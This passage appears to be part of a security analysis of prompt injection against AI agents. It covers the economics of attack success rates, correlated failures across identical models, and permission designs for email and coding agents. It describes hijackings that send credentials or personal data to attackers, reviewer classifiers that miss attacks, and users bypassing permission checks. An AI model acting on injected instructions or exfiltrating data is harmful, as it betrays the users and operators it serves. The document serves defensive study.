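Some evidence also suggests that training helps against attacks from outside the laboratory. OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that most attacks it sees against ChatGPT try to send secrets from a conversation to an outsider, and that the trained model refuses in most cases the company knows of. OpenAI cannot count the attacks it hasn't noticed. An attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email about "restructuring materials" that asked for an employee's name and address, worked half the time in testing.

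### What a lower success rate costs the attacker

An attacker who spends c on each attempt and succeeds with probability p spends an average of c / p on each success. Cutting p from 50% to 1% multiplies that cost by 50, but the attacker may not care if c is small. The costs below are invented for illustration:

| Attack | Cost per attempt | Cost per success at 50% | Cost per success at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
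| Bulk email | $0.01 | $0.02 | $1 |
| Email researched for one victim | $100 | $200 | $10,000 |

If a stolen tax return is worth $500 to a criminal, training makes the researched attack unprofitable but not the bulk attack. An injection on a web page can be even cheaper, since the attacker writes it once and pays nothing more when another agent reads it.

The cost of an attempt is also likely to fall. Google expects more and better attacks because agents are now capable enough to be valuable targets and attackers have started automating their work with AI. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes attackers' use of generative models as reaching industrial scale. If a model can research a victim for a few cents, an email based on that research costs little more than a bulk email.

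Training a model to resist prompt injection is only partly like filtering spam. A fraudulent email that passes the filter still has to persuade a person, whereas a hijacked agent can act at once. OpenAI's comparison with a customer-service worker who can issue refunds is better. The employer trains the worker to recognise dishonest customers but expects some to succeed, so it uses software to limit refunds. In this example, the imperfect defence is acceptable because the limit restricts the losses when the worker is deceived.

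### One message and 10,000 assistants

Suppose a stranger plants one message that 10,000 people's assistants read. If the attack succeeds 50% of the time, the expected number of hijackings is 5,000. At 1% it is 100, so the lower rate spares 4,900 people.

If a malicious message reaches 10,000 assistants and has a 1% chance of hijacking each one, at least one hijacking is almost certain. Assuming the outcomes are independent, the probability that every assistant resists is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^-44. Even at 0.2%, the single-attempt rate reported for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, the message would hijack about 20 assistants on average, and the chance of it hijacking none would be about two in a billion. The success rate would have to be about 0.007% for an even chance of no hijackings.

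How the losses combine determines whether the 4,900 spared or the one near-certain success matters more. Suppose each hijacking costs its victim $200 and harms nobody else. Cutting the success rate from 50% to 1% then reduces the expected loss from $1 million to $20,000. Losses that add up like this fall in proportion to the success rate, and an operator can compare the saving with the cost of the defence.

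Now suppose the 10,000 assistants belong to employees of one company, and all of them can read a document containing the password to its customer database. The attacker needs the password only once, so the database is lost whether the message hijacks one assistant or 5,000. If that costs the company $1 million, then

expected loss = $1 million × probability of at least one hijacking

This is practically $1 million at either success rate. Training has saved the company almost nothing against this message.

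How much a theft matters can depend on who is deciding. A company that provides assistants to the public can estimate how many tax returns attackers will steal and reduce that number, but a user has only one tax return for last year, and if it is stolen, nobody can make it secret again.

### When delay is worth something

If an attacker needs only one success, a lower success rate mainly delays it. With a constant 1% chance per attempt, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average, compared with two at 50%. At one email a day, that is more than three months instead of two days.

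The delay helps if somebody notices the failures and stops the attacker. Let d be the probability that a failed attempt leads to this. The probability that the attacker succeeds first is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance that a failure gets the attacker stopped | Attacker succeeds first, p = 50% | Attacker succeeds first, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 98% | 34% |
| 10% | 91% | 9% |

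Without monitoring, training cannot stop an attacker who never gives up. Monitoring hardly helps a weak model, because the attacker usually succeeds before anyone notices. Training and monitoring together reduce the attacker's chance of success to 9% in the last row, which is a good reason to follow David C's advice to record and respond to failed tool calls.

The calculation assumes that failed attacks are visible and that a stopped attacker cannot return. But an attacker reveals nothing new when an agent ignores their malicious web page, and one who loses an email account can open another. Successful attacks may leave even less evidence. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that after an injection has made an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

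### When every user has the same model

The 10,000 outcomes are unlikely to be independent. In December 2025, OpenAI said it had given a newly trained version of its model to all users of its Atlas browser agent. A text that hijacks this version for one user may hijack it for many others.

At the opposite extreme from independence, 1% of messages would hijack every assistant and the other 99% would hijack none. The average success rate and the expected number of hijackings would not change:

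| | Independent outcomes | Identical outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected hijackings per message | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one | Almost 100% | 1% |
| Usual number of hijackings | 80 to 120 | None, or very rarely 10,000 |

An attacker who first tests messages on a private account will send only one that works, and that message will hijack all 10,000 identical assistants. The assistants look safer if the attacker picks a message at random, but the 1% average covers all the messages the attacker tried, most of which no victim will see.

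Real systems fall somewhere in between. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code, which sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The prompt worked in 24 of 25 repetitions. This was direct injection, but it shows how consistently one text can work on one model. OpenAI's "restructuring" email worked less consistently, and everyday use adds more variation because people make different requests and have different mail in their inboxes.

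Using models from several companies may reduce the overlap without removing it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests by Trajectory Labs that used attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on. Against Anthropic's newer models without extra safeguards, the average was 0.09%. Anthropic commissioned the tests, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, so they are better evidence that attacks carry over between models than of which product is safer.

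Sharing a model lets a new attack reach many users at once, but it also makes repairs faster because the developer can protect them all together after discovering the attack. OpenAI says it can reproduce attacks it observes and use them to update its training and other safeguards for everyone. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that Google can block a new attack by changing the settings of its policy engine, which takes less time than retraining a model.

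### What companies, researchers and officials disagree about

None of the large AI companies discussed here, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, claims to have eliminated prompt injection. OpenAI says it may never do so, and Gavish, who works on Google's security team, writes that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says the company's safeguards are "not a guarantee" even together, and asks customers to think carefully about what tools, data and permissions they give an agent.

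All of them combine training or detection with limits that ordinary code enforces. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reports that the prevailing view among security researchers is that nobody can prevent prompt injection, which is close to what the companies say.

Some of the sharpest criticism is therefore a difference of emphasis. Willison called a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" while discussing Google's tests of injections that steal private data, where one successful attack can be enough. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion in its account of how it contains Claude, writing that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective, which is why it can't stand alone". Willison (2026) called that account "fantastic" because it documents the limits on what each product can reach.

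They do disagree about whether to release an agent when those limits leave serious harm possible. In August 2025 Anthropic was testing a browser extension that could act without asking the user. New safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on it from 23.6% to 11.2%, which Anthropic called a meaningful improvement. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine such an agent being a good idea without completely reliable protection.

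By November the rate was 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5, measured with a different attacker, and Anthropic made the extension available to everyone on its Max plan. It still described a 1% rate as meaningful risk. Willison and Anthropic both expect some attacks to succeed, but they disagree about whether the agent is useful enough to justify that risk. David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, advises that a system may be a poor use of a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The system's owner has to make that judgement, and the guidance doesn't set a threshold for it.

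Views also differ on how well a model could resist injection. Anthropic hopes for agents that handle high-value tasks without significant risk of injection. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, but adds that using one may not always be feasible or affordable. Neither position contradicts David C's view that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, because a model can be harder to deceive than any employee without being guaranteed to resist every attack.

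Despite agreement that agents need limits outside the model, the strongest limits are not in common use. The Sophos practitioner found no mainstream programming agent that had adopted CaMeL or the two-model design, and noted that sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, are often off by default.

### Do low success rates lead operators to grant more access?

A partial defence can backfire if it leads people to give an agent more power. The expected loss from an attack is its chance of success multiplied by the damage it does if it succeeds. If training cuts the success rate from 50% to 1%, extra access that makes a hijacking 50 times as damaging cancels the benefit. Moving an agent from one person's inbox to a company's servers could easily increase the damage that much.

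Agents' access has grown while attack success rates have fallen. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that it now routinely grants such access. It says adoption has widened because failures have become less likely and because doing without agents means giving up more as they become more capable. Anthropic also says that its progress on robustness informed its decision to offer the browser extension to more people. This is direct evidence that a lower attack success rate can lead a company to expose more users to attacks.

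Users have also relaxed their own controls. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. These figures don't show that users had read about attack success rates or felt safer because of them, and many may just have wanted fewer interruptions.

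Nobody appears to have tested the causal claim directly, for example by showing operators different success rates and recording how much access they grant. Some evidence also suggests that more autonomy need not mean more harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, the sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, a model graded the harm, and most of the harmful actions may have been unrelated to injection.

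Favourable test results can encourage overconfidence in other ways. The Decoder's headline suggested that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based injection after it resisted attacks in 129 scenarios. Help Net Security warns that a vendor's thousands of successful test attacks may be a few tricks in different words. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of agent safety by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), says that organisations reuse safeguards from low-risk systems in high-risk ones, often because they deploy agents faster than they assess them. The survey does not measure how often this happens.

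An operator can avoid the problem by setting an agent's permissions on the assumption that an attack will succeed. The attack success rate then does not affect whether the agent may do something that would be unacceptable even once, but it still helps the operator estimate how much smaller losses will add up to. Three systems show how these two questions lead to different decisions.

### A summariser without tools

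A program that can only summarise documents for a reader is reasonable to deploy. Ordinary code should supply only the documents the user has chosen, process each one separately, display the summary as plain text and keep no memory between sessions.

Most of the remaining protection comes from training, because no rule can check that a summary is honest. If each successful injection wastes a little of a reader's time, halving the attack success rate halves the total time wasted. Almost any improvement is worth having if it does not make the summaries worse.

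The remaining risk, which is not small, is that a summary contains errors the attacker chose. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, made such errors in a third of the cases that Gong and colleagues tested. Readers should therefore check account numbers, deadlines and anything else they would act on in the summary against the original.

Syed and colleagues put information retrieval and drafts that people review in the lowest of their four risk tiers, because the results are easy to verify. They put healthcare in the highest tier, where failures can be irreversible. A summariser without tools would still be unsafe if a clinic chose treatments from summaries that nobody checked. The clinic should require a clinician to check the record or do without the summariser.

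### The email assistant

The email assistant can be worth deploying if code switches off file search and sending during summaries, limits recipients to approved addresses at other times, and requires the user to review sensitive attachments. Code also has to control links and images. OpenAI's Safe Url, for example, tries to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then asks the user to confirm the transfer or blocks it.

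Approval requests should be rare. In Anthropic's study, paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were programming, so the figures may not apply to email.

Training's remaining role is to make misuse of the permitted actions rarer and to reduce the number of malicious approval requests that reach the user. Users can also help by giving specific instructions, which OpenAI recommends over broad ones such as asking an agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed.

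The remaining risks include false summaries, misleading messages to trusted people, mistakes in the list of recipients, and users who approve the wrong thing. Most offices could probably tolerate these risks for routine correspondence, but a journalist whose inbox identifies a confidential source could not tolerate even one leak. An assistant connected to that inbox should have no way to send anything out, including through a summary. If the journalist cannot confirm this, they should not connect the assistant.

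### A coding agent with production credentials

A coding agent might read public bug reports, install packages from the internet, hold the credentials for the live system that a company's customers use, and release changes without review. The company should not deploy such an agent, however low its attack success rate.

One success could expose every customer's data, and attempts take little effort because anyone can file a bug report. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. If the company faced a similar attacker and a breach would cost it $10 million, its expected loss from 100 attempts would be $500,000 to $600,000. It also couldn't limit the attacker to 100 attempts.

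A second model that reviews each action can still miss attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, tested one such model, the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it still missed 7% of them. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in normal use may be lower. Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

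The company can still use an agent to write code. The agent should work on a copy of the project in a sandbox that denies network access by default, with no production credentials on the same machine. A person should review its changes, and a separate job with its own credentials and no shared cache should release them. This arrangement would also have protected the credentials in Anthropic's February exercise. The employee had supplied the malicious prompt, so neither the model nor a classifier had an obvious basis for blocking it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing connections would have worked.

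Some tasks do need access to the live system. The Sophos practitioner describes a design in which the agent can request only named operations, such as listing a firewall's rules, and a separate program holds the credential and makes the call. This is safer than attaching the credential to whatever request the agent writes, because a hijacked agent could send that request, credential included, to the attacker. A hijacked agent can still request any of the named operations, so the company should offer only those whose misuse it could tolerate.

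In this safer version, training means that less malicious code reaches the reviewer and the agent's working copy suffers less damage. The main remaining risk is that the reviewer approves a subtle flaw. The controls may also have bugs, especially the parts a company writes itself. Anthropic found that established sandboxing software held up in its products, but a network filter it had built let files out through an approved address.

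If an agent cannot do the work within these limits, people should keep doing it. Developers sometimes make this decision themselves. In 2025 Anthropic blocked its browser agent from financial websites, and in April 2026 it decided not to ship Claude Mythos Preview because it judged that the model could do too much damage.
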